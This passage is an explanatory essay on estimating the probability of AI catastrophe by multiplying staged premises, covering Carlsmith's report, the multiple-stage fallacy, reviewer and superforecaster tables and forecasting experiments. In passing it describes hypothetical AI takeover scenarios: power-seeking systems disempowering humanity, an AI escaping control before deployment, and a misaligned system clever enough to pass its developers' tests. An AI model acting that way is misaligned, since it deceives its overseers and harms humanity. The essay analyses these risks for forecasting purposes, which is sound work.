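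The chain rule doesn't push estimates down by itself, either. A forecaster who gives 98% to each of six premises gets 89%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain can express that view in stages, but then has to defend six specific numbers. Carlsmith gives probabilities mainly because he thinks that even rough numbers like his make disagreement more productive than a phrase like "significant risk" does. For instance, a reader who now regards the first two premises as settled can set both to 100%, and his estimate becomes 9.9%.

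Carlsmith accepts that staged estimates have their own biases. Forecasters may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and if they are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, adding premises will lower the final probability. But he points out that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many separate things must all happen.

For example, a forecaster who considers only H and F assumes that somebody builds powerful systems that plan, and she may never ask whether this is so. Carlsmith gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false because collections of specialised systems that don't plan might do most of the work. On his numbers, H and F together have a probability of 0.40 × 0.26, or about 10%, but only within the 520 futures in which people can build APS systems and badly want to. If the forecaster reports that 10% as the chance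 of catastrophe by 2070, her figure is nearly double his estimate.

Dividing the question also lets each step be judged on its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence for one step, such as a demonstration that AI can do serious harm, is not evidence for the other steps on the path to extinction. They give no probabilities, and they reject a single multiplication for every kind of AI catastrophe, because misuse by people, careless organisations and misaligned systems have different causes and safeguards.

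This is a limit on what any one chain can deliver, and it can be written as a sum:

P(catastrophe) = P(all the premises hold and catastrophe follows) + P(catastrophe happens although some premise is false)

Multiplying the stages gives only the first term. Carlsmith's second term includes a system that escapes before anyone decides to deploy it and one that somebody builds out of scientific curiosity, and he thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. His estimate excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as people using AI to seize control. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment, including deliberate misuse, at about 8%. That is three times his figure for misalignment, and he doesn't break the 8% into stages.

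## The charge that staged estimates come out too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying probabilities through a list of stages tends to give too low an answer, even when the forecaster knows about conditional probability. He described this problem, the multiple-stage fallacy, in a post that the blogger jefftk quotes and disputes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). His argument has three parts.

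The charge is mainly about conditioning. Some forecasters simply multiply marginal probabilities. Others know that each estimate should assume the earlier stages happened, but don't adjust enough, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen. Yudkowsky also objects that the list of stages may leave out other routes to the outcome, so that some of the listed stages aren't necessary. And people prefer moderate probabilities. If nobody is willing to say 97%, a long enough list makes any outcome look improbable, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen it.

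### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each and 2% overall. The Washington Times (2016) was still repeating the 2% figure the following June. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%.

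By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures gave him a 50% chance of passing each of the other two, or 25% overall. Prediction markets, where people bet on the result, gave him about 75%. Yudkowsky read this as roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention once he had them.

The market was an unstable benchmark. Political Wire's *Trump Has to Win on First Ballot* (2016) reports that the betting exchange Betfair had Trump at 56% on 1 April, down from about 70% the week before. Bettors also gave a 63% chance that the convention would need more than one ballot, and Silver complained that the two prices made little sense together. If Trump won every convention that ended on the first ballot, those wins would account for 37 of the 56 points. To make up the other 19, he would need to win 30% of the conventions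 that went to more ballots. Even so, 56% is more than double the 25% that Silver's stages implied.

A market price in March can't show that the 2% estimate from the previous August was wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a low early figure may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised a lot of people. Replacing the last two stages with the market's 75%, and leaving the first four at 50%, would only raise the August estimate to 4.7%. He objected that anyone who supposes Trump has already won four stages should picture a stronger candidate than Trump seemed to be in August.

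Suppose a forecaster in August 2015 thinks there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who would pass each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who would pass each stage 40% of the time. In August, the forecaster would give Trump a 50% chance of passing any given stage, as Silver did. But each stage Trump passes is evidence that he is strong, so the forecaster should then raise his chance of passing the next one.

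| Stage | Seen from August | Supposing the earlier stages | Supposing them, but moving only halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 50% | 58% | 54% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 50% | 68% | 59% |
| Winnowing | 50% | 77% | 64% |
| Delegate accumulation | 50% | 83% | 67% |
| Endgame | 50% | 87% | 68% |
| All six | 1.6% | 11% | 4.6% |

The forecaster who multiplies the August column uses the wrong quantity. The forecaster in the last column uses the right one but estimates it poorly, because she moves only half as far from 50% as she should. Her answer is nearly three times the first forecaster's but still less than half of what her own beliefs imply.

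In this example, Trump's chance of passing the last two stages after passing the first four is 72%, close to the market price. This isn't evidence about his actual chances, since other invented numbers would give other answers.

It is also unclear whether Silver made the mistake Yudkowsky describes. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he said that he had relied on "educated guesses" instead of a statistical model, and that there were too few comparable candidates to justify so low a number. He later suggested that 10–12% would have been a better starting point. A reader of Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, explained where that range came from. Silver had counted six to eight earlier candidates like Trump, all of whom lost. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at first, the chance of success after n failures and no successes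 is 1/(n + 2), which gives 12.5% for six failures and 10% for eight.

So reading "none out of eight" as "almost never" may have contributed as much to the 2% as the stages did. Sam Wang, who forecast the same race from polls, distrusted the revision too. He thought the new number was high enough to reduce embarrassment and low enough to keep Silver's credibility, and doubted that anyone would have seen it if Trump had lost. Silver also pointed out that a single event is a poor test of a probability. One nomination can illustrate the fallacy without showing how common it is.

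### The pull towards the middle

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, made this charge against Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he considers the three-premise version of the argument and gives 85% to people being able to build the systems, 95% to alignment being difficult, and 95% to disempowerment. These multiply to 77%, compared with Carlsmith's roughly 5%. Soares thinks even 77% is "a bit too low", partly because he suspects himself of the multiple-stage fallacy.

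He tested the suspicion by giving off-the-cuff probabilities for the six-premise version, to the nearest 5%: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. They multiply to about 69%, so splitting the argument more finely lowered his estimate by eight points.

Some of the drop could be legitimate, because the six premises require slightly more than the three. But his rounding explains a good part of it. In the short version he gave 95% to disempowerment as a single step. In the long version he split that step into enormous damage and then full disempowerment, and gave 95% to each, which makes 90%. To keep the original 95% he would have needed about 97.5% for each half, but a forecaster who rounds to the nearest 5% has to choose either 95% or 100%.

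Soares argued that forecasters who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. He noted that Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two figures, and worried that it was mostly a product of the method.

That suspicion is hard to confirm. If the pull towards 50% determined Carlsmith's answers, his three-premise estimate should be about eight times his six-premise one, but the two are almost equal. He has doubts about the three-premise estimate, though, so their agreement doesn't rule the suspicion out either.

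Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many parts. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. A forecaster should break that into pieces and multiply their probabilities. He thought a forecaster should split an argument where it naturally divides and, if some underlying fact drives several premises, make that fact a premise. In the Trump example, this would mean estimating how likely Trump is to be a strong candidate (20%) and how likely a strong candidate is to pass all six stages (53%). Multiplying these gives 10.6%, and the chance that he passes them as a weak candidate adds another 0.3 points.

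Carlsmith also conceded part of Soares's argument that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to disempower humanity completely. He said he had been considering a change to his premise about full disempowerment, because such disempowerment might accompany damage on that scale more often than his 40% estimate implied.

### Supposing that a stage has already gone wrong

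The estimate by Bentham's Bulldog faces a more specific version of the same criticism. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that the Bulldog describes each stage's probability as conditional on the earlier stages. But he argues that the reasons given for each number don't take that condition into account.

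For example, the Bulldog's third stage is the chance that more sophisticated methods align an AI after ordinary training, the second stage, has failed to. One of his reasons for optimism is that developers can direct a system's drives through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Harms objects that stage 3 assumes reinforcement learning has already failed. A commenter pointed out that the Bulldog was using the name of one training technique to mean ordinary alignment methods in general, and Harms accepted the correction. If anything, this makes the overlap between the stages worse, because a broader stage 2 means that more of the methods stage 3 relies on are assumed to have failed already.

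Harms suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. This doesn't change the result, because two 30% chances of failure already multiply to 9%. But a forecaster who is comfortable giving each stage a 70% chance of success may hesitate to give the merged stage 91%, and that hesitation would be a sign that at least one of the 70% figures was too high.

Another of Harms's examples is less convincing. At the fifth stage, the Bulldog says that an AI might need to run experiments it couldn't hide before it could kill everyone. Harms answers that by then nobody has shut the AI down, so it no longer needs to hide. That follows if people saw the danger and ignored it, but if the AI got this far because nobody noticed the danger, a visible experiment could still alert them.

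### Routes the stages leave out

Yudkowsky complains that a chain of stages can leave out some ways of reaching the outcome, which makes the estimate too low even when every number in the chain is right. In Trump's case the last stage proved unnecessary, because he won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention.

For H and F, the most obvious missing route is that alignment is easy and people botch it anyway. Carlsmith named this case in his reply to Soares, though he did not think it and similar cases made up close to half of the risk. Michael Dickens, who writes on AI risk, has put a number on it, considering a world in which aligning AI is about as hard as building a steam engine. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has written that he doesn't expect developers to fail in such a world. Dickens disagrees. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, yet when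 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, he left out the brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. A similar oversight with superintelligent AI might leave nobody to fix it.

In one of Dickens's stories, a developer aligns a system that is almost dangerous and then scales it up. The old methods fail on the new system in ways a little tinkering would have fixed, but the new system is clever enough to pass the tests. In another, the developer knows how to align its system but skips the work because a rival is close behind. Dickens's off-the-cuff estimate of the risk of extinction from misaligned AI is about 10% if alignment is easy *and* the methods that work on weaker systems carry over to superintelligence. This estimate fits the "alignment is not hard" row of the two-by-two table fairly well. If the methods stop working before anyone can fix them, ordinary effort was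 not enough, so that case belongs under H.

In the first table of futures, alignment is easy in 50 of the 100, so Dickens's 10% figure raises the number of catastrophes from 40 to 45. In the second table, where hard alignment frightens institutions into acting, it raises the number from 15 to 20. The addition matters most to forecasters who think alignment is probably easy. If P(H) is 0.1 and P(F|H) is 0.8, the joint probability is 0.08, and the easy-alignment route adds 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09. More than half of the risk then comes from futures where alignment is easy, which a forecaster would miss even with a correct estimate of P(F|H).

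An optimist needn't accept Dickens's 10%. Dickens thinks the overall risk is much higher than that, and someone with more faith in developers might say 1%, which would add less than a percentage point. Whether the route is missing at all also depends on how the premises are worded. When Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of solving alignment at 70%, Harms takes him to mean that developers find a solution in time and use it in every system that matters. On that reading, a company's carelessness already counts as a failure at that stage, so adding Dickens's 10% to the Bulldog's total would count it twice.

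Another route is that precautions fail against a hard problem. If they failed in 3 of the 10 futures in the first table where alignment is hard and institutions respond, the total would rise from 45 to 48.

### What each error costs with only two premises

The preference for moderate numbers lowers an estimate by compounding across premises, so having only two premises limits its effect. Two answers of 50% multiply to 25%. To get a two-premise estimate as low as Silver's 1.6%, a forecaster would have to answer about 12.5% both times, which is not a moderate number.

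The habit can still distort a two-premise estimate. A forecaster who would on reflection give both premises 95%, but writes 70% for each because it sounds modest, reports 49% when she believes 90%. An optimist who believes the premises are 10% and 20% likely, but writes 30% and 40%, reports 12% when he believes 2%. The habit pulls estimates towards 25%, so it lowers those of pessimists and raises those of optimists.

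Errors of conditioning and omission matter more in the middle of the range. The table takes P(H) = P(F) = 0.5 and P(F|H) = 0.8 from the first table of futures, and uses Dickens's 10% for the missing route.

| What the forecaster does | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the two marginals | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Supposes H, but moves only halfway from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.65 | 0.325 |
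| Supposes H fully | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Supposes H fully and adds catastrophe when alignment is easy | 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 | 0.45 |

Conditioning accounts for 15 of the 20 points between the first row and the last. If hard alignment makes institutions more careful, as in the second table of futures, the same mistakes push the estimate up, and the halfway forecaster gets 0.20 instead of 0.15. So failing to condition can bias the estimate in either direction. It lowers the estimate in Yudkowsky's examples because each stage makes the next more likely, but whether H makes F more likely is in dispute.

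### Arguments that there are many ways to fail

The pull towards middling probabilities also affects arguments in which any one of several things would be enough. As the estimates for n alternatives move towards 50%, the estimated chance that at least one of them happens moves towards 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 87.5% for three and about 98% for six. Soares makes this point against Carlsmith, who had tried restating his argument in terms of survival. The restated argument has the same structure, because humanity survives if any of the premises is false, so moderate probabilities make survival look very likely.

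Soares then builds a chain of conditions for survival. Suppose that to survive until 2070 humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone trying to be sensibly uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, and end up with a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares doesn't hold these numbers, but uses them to show that the result depends on whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires every condition to be met.

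Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three conditions. This is Yudkowsky's complaint about missing routes, applied to routes to survival. If humanity were sure to survive when all three conditions held, and had a 20% chance when at least one failed, the total would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38%.

An informal argument may have no numbers to correct. A writer who calls the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", meaning that many separate paths lead to it, invites the reader to give each path a modest probability and add them up. The blogger jefftk gives a simple check. Someone who assigns 50% each to "we go to war", "we go to war with Russia" and "we go to war with China" has contradicted himself, unless he thinks the country would fight either both or neither.

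Harms similarly splits the Bulldog's fourth stage, which gives a 60% chance that a frightening near miss leads people to shut AI down, into five steps. The AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He then answers the Bulldog with the Bulldog's own remark that five stages at 80% come to about one in three. But success at one step makes others more likely. People who have noticed something terrifying are more likely to band together, and governments that have banded together are more likely to win. With 80% for the first step and 90% for each of the others, the result is 52%, not far from the Bulldog's 60%.

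Harms knows that the method can produce a high probability of doom, because his best illustration does so. A forecaster estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI for a century by going year by year. She knows nothing in particular about 2093, so 99% seems to her a fair chance of surviving it, and she gives the same answer for every other year. But 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so she has committed herself to a 63% chance of doom, though none of her yearly estimates sounded alarming.

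Her mistake is to ignore the evidence she would gain by surviving until 2093. Suppose she gives even odds to a world where superintelligence carries a 2% risk every year and a world where it carries none. The risk in the first year is then 1%, as she said. After 67 years without disaster, though, she should think it about 80% likely that she is in the safe world, and the risk in 2093 falls to 0.4%. Over the whole century, the chance of doom is 43% instead of 63%.

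Bentham's Bulldog writes in his own defence that "errors are possible in both directions." He cites the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts because the details make it vivid. So a bias towards low numbers doesn't show that a particular low number is wrong. To show that, a critic has to find a stage where the forecaster didn't fully assume that the earlier stages had happened, as Harms tries to do, or name a missing route and say how likely it is.

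### Guessing the answer directly

Yudkowsky said that he had never used staged estimates and that nobody else should try, since even Silver could not do so successfully. That advice assumes that another method works better.

His other target was jefftk, who had estimated the odds that cryonics would work for him, meaning that his body would be frozen after death and later revived. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. jefftk replied that, as he had explained in a footnote, each probability assumed that none of the earlier problems had occurred. For instance, he had estimated the chance that his cryonics company would go bankrupt if society had not collapsed. He had also rated it unlikely that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, because a civilisation able to scan his brain would probably have very cheap computers. He granted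 that nobody can fully adjust for a string of surprises that haven't happened, and thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

He defended the method in general with an example from business. A company that wants to predict how many visitors to its website will buy something estimates the share who click, the share of those who sign up, and the share of those who pay. According to jefftk, these estimates do a lot better than guessing the final figure in one go. But a company can measure these conditional shares directly, for example by counting how many of the people who signed up went on to pay. Forecasters of AI risk have to imagine the conditions instead, which Yudkowsky says people do badly.

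Bates's survey provides a small comparison on this subject. The staged answers multiplied to about a fifth less than the average answer to his single question about the whole chain, as Yudkowsky would predict. But we can't tell from the survey which was closer to the true probability, because nobody knows what that is.

A staged estimate at least lets other people find the mistake. The first version of jefftk's cryonics estimate included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for reasons he had not named. A reader noticed, and he corrected it in the next version.

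## Whether forecasters can condition well enough

Defenders and critics of staged estimates both accept the chain rule, but they disagree about whether people can really imagine the earlier stages coming true before they judge the next one. Some evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, which had about a dozen people review Carlsmith's report. Most gave their own probabilities for his six premises.

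In 2023 a blogger put those answers on a log-odds scale, which spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%, and calculated the correlation across reviewers between each pair of premises. Of the 15 pairs among the six premises, 13 had positive correlations. Reviewers who gave a high number to one premise tended to give high numbers to the others.

If the sign of each correlation were a fair coin toss, at least 13 of the 15 would be positive only about 0.4% of the time. The blogger told readers to put almost no trust in that figure. The correlations all come from the same few people, so they aren't independent. He had also dropped one reviewer and filled in several answers for Soares, who had given single probabilities for groups of premises. Filling them in puts near-certain numbers in five columns, which pushes the correlations up. The blogger also wondered in a footnote whether he would have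 included the calculation if it hadn't supported his view.

He thinks people judge many premises with the same few rules of thumb. Someone who believes that incentives usually beat good intentions will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them carelessly. A sceptic who supposes that one premise came true should become less confident in the rule that made him doubt it, but people find it harder to change a general outlook than a belief about one fact.

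The blogger gives more weight to a second effect. People usually estimate AI risk because somebody else has already called it high. A sceptic who supposes that three unlikely premises came true is supposing that the pessimist was right three times. He should therefore trust the pessimist more about the fourth, even if he doesn't understand the pessimist's reasons. The blogger compares him to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader will hesitate to do the same with Boeing, though he has learned nothing new about the company.

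There is a theorem along these lines about logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to logical statements. If a simple procedure keeps producing statements consistent with everything the reasoner takes as given, the reasoner's probability for the next statement, conditional on all the earlier ones, tends to 1. But the theorem describes the limit of an endless list, so it doesn't establish how much to trust a pessimist by the fourth or sixth premise.

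### Correlated estimates and dependent events

The 13 positive correlations are facts about the reviewers and don't show that the events depend on each other. If a hundred people estimated the chance of rain in Lima next Tuesday and the chance that a certain horse wins in Kentucky, bold people might give high numbers to both and cautious people low numbers to both. Their answers would then correlate even though the events are unrelated.

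Forecasters can also believe that hard alignment and institutional failure are dependent without their answers being correlated. If a hundred forecasters all accepted the first table of futures, with P(F|H) at 0.8 and P(F|not H) at 0.2, their answers would be identical and there would be no correlation to measure. Yet each would believe that hard alignment makes institutional failure four times as likely.

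Carlsmith's reviewers were also giving conditional probabilities, so each number should already account for any dependence between the events. A reviewer who gives high numbers to both premise 3 and premise 5 may have conditioned perfectly, so the correlations can't show that anyone failed to condition.

However, disagreement between people does make H and F dependent for someone who has to rely on them. Suppose one adviser gives H and F a probability of 0.9 each, another gives them 0.1 each, and both think H and F are independent. A listener who can't tell which adviser is right might average their answers to get 0.5 for each premise, then multiply to get 0.25. But the joint probability is 0.81 if the first adviser is right and 0.01 if the second is, which averages to 0.41.

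The chain rule gives the same answer. If H turns out true, the odds are 9 to 1 that the first adviser is the one to believe, so:

P(F|H) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(H and F) = 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41

If H turns out false, the same reasoning gives P(F|not H) = 0.18. The listener should treat the premises as strongly dependent even though neither adviser does, because learning whether H is true would help her decide which adviser to trust about F.

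The effect reverses if the adviser who gives the higher probability for H gives the lower one for F. If one says 0.9 for H and 0.1 for F, and the other says 0.1 and 0.9, the average of the products is 0.09, well below 0.25, the product of the averages. Multiplying averages would therefore overestimate the risk for a listener whose advisers who are pessimistic about alignment mostly trust governments.

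The 0.41 also depends on the assumption that an adviser who is right about H is more likely to be right about F. Suppose the first adviser is a good engineer whose opinions on politics are worthless. Then H coming true is little reason to trust his view of institutions, and 0.25 may be the better answer. Advisers' answers on H and F could be correlated because some advisers understand AI better or because some are gloomier, and only better understanding is a reason to trust someone more.

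### What the reviewers and superforecasters said

The table compares Carlsmith's numbers with those of the nine reviewers who answered all six questions. The last row gives the median answers of a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| | 1. APS systems possible | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 5. Humanity disempowered | 6. Existential catastrophe | Overall |
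|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
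| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The averaging problem affects these answers. Averaging the nine reviewers' answers at each stage and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, but multiplying each reviewer's six answers first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's products account for nearly three quarters of the second figure, so its reliability depends heavily on whether those two reviewers deserve the same weight as the rest.

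Assuming the early premises are true would increase that weight. Suppose an onlooker initially trusts Kokotajlo and Ben Garfinkel equally. Kokotajlo gave the first three premises a combined probability of 52%, and Garfinkel gave them 3.6%. If all three turn out to be true, the onlooker should give Kokotajlo's forecast about 14 times as much weight as Garfinkel's. The onlooker's probability for premise 4 should then be 87%, close to Kokotajlo's 90%, rather than 70%, the average of the two forecasts.

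The overall column is less informative than it looks, because eight of the nine reviewers probably just multiplied their six answers. Their overall figures match the products, apart from rounding. The exception is Kokotajlo, whose answers multiply to 44% but who put the overall risk at 65%. He raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review and would expect it to make the product too low, though his 65% may also include catastrophes that don't pass through all six premises.

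Some reviewers explained how they had conditioned. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, put premise 6 at 50%, against Carlsmith's 95%, partly because of what he thought the earlier premises implied. He expected people to fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, and probably to win. So if an AI had taken over anyway, he thought its goals were probably only slightly off and people hadn't minded enough to stop it. His example was a system that maximises economic output and neglects opera.

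Carlsmith replied that when the first five premises hold, people mostly did want to stop the takeover but couldn't. Both men supposed the same events and drew opposite conclusions, so telling them to "condition properly" wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

Aschenbrenner's figures also show how a forecaster can count the same doubt twice. He said that his 20% for premise 5 mostly counted only catastrophic takeovers. If so, that figure already leaves out mild takeovers, and they can't also be a reason to lower his figure for premise 6. He did have another reason for putting premise 6 at 50%, which was that an AI might turn out to have better values than people. If that was his only reason, he didn't count any doubt twice.

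Garfinkel had trouble with an earlier step. In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he wrote that he found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately. A trillion dollars of damage might mean a financial crash, a pandemic or the collapse of a valuable company. These differ in how close they bring humanity to losing control, so a forecaster can't fully suppose that the damage has happened without knowing which event to imagine. He would rather have skipped premise 4 and estimated disempowerment directly.

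Lifland thought Carlsmith's framing lowered people's estimates. The premises describe how a catastrophe might happen, which encourages readers to picture particular systems and consider whether they would disempower humanity. Lifland wanted readers to estimate instead how likely the world is to reach a state where *no* developer will deploy such a system. He compared that state to the "win conditions" of a board game, the positions from which a player can be fairly confident of winning.

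The two questions should give consistent answers, but the number of developers is easier to overlook in the first. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a disastrous system. The chance that at least one does is 88%. Someone who pictures one typical developer will find 88% absurdly confident, and Lifland suspected that readers avoid such high numbers even when they are right.

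Carlsmith answered that aiming at a good outcome would bring in too much, including human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI, though he agreed that a state in which nobody deploys such systems matters. Lifland accepted that non-AI risks were outside the report's scope. He still multiplied his own six answers, and got 30% because several of them were high. His complaint is therefore about the numbers people put into the chain. He puts the risk of any AI-caused existential catastrophe at 35–40%.

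Good Judgment had 21 superforecasters review Carlsmith's report, first alone and then as a team that could challenge each other's views, with final updates in May 2023. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, including 58% for alignment difficulty against his 40%. But given those three premises, they put the chance that the systems go on to disempower humanity at about 1.25% (0.25 × 0.05), while he put it at 26%. This 20-fold gap is in the part of the argument that depends most on how people and institutions respond.

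Yudkowsky would suspect that the superforecasters hadn't fully assumed premise 4 was true when they gave premise 5 a probability of only 5%. But they may just as well have assumed it and concluded that a trillion dollars of damage would make people act, and their numbers don't show which they did.

The forecasters' medians for each stage multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole chain. This gap doesn't necessarily mean they conditioned poorly, because medians can violate the chain rule even when every forecaster follows it. Suppose three people give two stages 90% and 40%, 40% and 90%, and 40% and 40%. The median for each stage is 40%, and those medians multiply to 16%. But the three people's own products are 36%, 36% and 16%, so the median product is 36%.

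The superforecasters also estimated a shorter chain of probabilities. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work) by 2070 and, if it arrived by 2070, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The product is 2.4%. Some of the difference from 1% comes from the extra 130 years, and Carlsmith's premises also exclude some ways AI could escape control.

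### Experiments on combining and supposing

Psychologists have tested how well people judge the probability of several events happening together, and of one event supposing another happens. The errors they found often run in opposite directions.

In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets on coloured marbles. One bet paid if a single draw from a half-red bag was red, a 50% chance. Another paid if seven draws from a 90% red bag were all red, with the marble put back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, though that bet wins only 48% of the time. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a 10% red bag, though that bet wins 52% of the time. So people tend to overrate the chance that everything on a list happens and underrate the chance that at least one thing does.

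Forecasters have made a similar mistake about politics. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high.

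These results matter for the advice to guess the answer directly. A direct guess that is higher than the product of the stages, as in Bates's survey, may itself be too high, and the true value could easily lie between the two.

Experiments on updating give Yudkowsky more support. In the 1960s Ward Edwards and his colleagues asked people about two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. People typically put the chance that it is the mostly red bag at 70–80%, but the correct answer is about 97%. If forecasters update as weakly when asked to suppose that three stages have happened, their probability for the fourth will be too low whenever the earlier stages make it more likely.

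In 2012 Jiaying Zhao and colleagues tested something closer to Yudkowsky's complaint, the difference between learning that an event happened and supposing that it did. In three experiments, supposing changed people's probabilities for a related event less than learning did. This is good evidence that the bias he describes exists, but the participants were ordinary people judging simple events, so the experiments don't show how large the bias is for a superforecaster thinking about AI.

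People sometimes update too much. In another well-known problem, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. Most people put the chance that it was blue near 80%, though it is 41%, because they ignore how rare blue taxis are. Similarly, someone who vividly imagines deceptive AI systems might forget that institutions usually manage to regulate dangerous products, and so put P(F|H) too high.

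Forecasters tend to overestimate the probability of a whole chain of events when they guess it directly. When they estimate each step conditional on the earlier ones, they tend to adjust too little from their unconditional estimates, which can make the product too high or too low.

### A test that could settle it

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues collected conditional forecasts about AI for *Conditional Trees* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024). They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

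The researchers scored each question by how far its answer was expected to move a forecast, as a percentage of the largest possible movement. The highest-scoring event among the superforecasters, at 6.3%, was AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. Questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

The study measured how much forecasters *expect* to change their minds, but the dispute here is whether those expectations are accurate. Only eight people made most of the forecasts, and they made them quickly, about unlikely events decades away. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as the questions resolve from 2030, whether the forecasters update as they said they would.

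Researchers could start a cheaper test now by asking each forecaster for P(H), P(F), P(F|H), P(F|not H) and the joint probability, at separate times so that she can't just multiply. Her answers for P(H) and the two conditional probabilities determine what her other two answers should be.

Suppose a forecaster gives P(H) = 0.5, P(F) = 0.6, P(F|H) = 0.7, P(F|not H) = 0.3 and P(H and F) = 0.45. Her conditional answers imply that P(F) is 0.5, not 0.6, and that P(H and F) is 0.35, not 0.45. Raising P(F|H) to 0.9 removes both mismatches, which suggests that she didn't move far enough when she supposed H. But lowering P(F) to 0.5 and P(H and F) to 0.35 also removes them, and Bar-Hillel's result gives a reason to suspect her joint probability. A coherence check can therefore detect an error without identifying which answer to change.

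To test whether forecasters condition well enough, researchers would have to score forecasts against events. They could use a few hundred chains of events that finish within months, such as a regulator opening an investigation, finding a violation and then imposing a fine. One group of forecasters would estimate the probability of each stage, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and another would estimate that of the whole chain. Suppose the first stage happens in 80 of 200 chains, and the forecasters had given the second stage an average probability of 60% if the first happened. If the second stage then happens in 56 of those 80 chains, or 70%, the forecasters had adjusted too little for the first. Researchers could also ask the same people again just after the first stage happened, to see how much more they changed their estimates when they learned it had happened than when they only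 assumed it.

A good record on such chains would make a forecaster's P(F|H) more credible, but nobody could score P(F|H) itself in the same way. Regulators announce their fines, so those forecasts can be checked, but there may never be a date on which anyone can say that alignment has turned out to be hard.

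## When one cause, such as opacity, affects both premises

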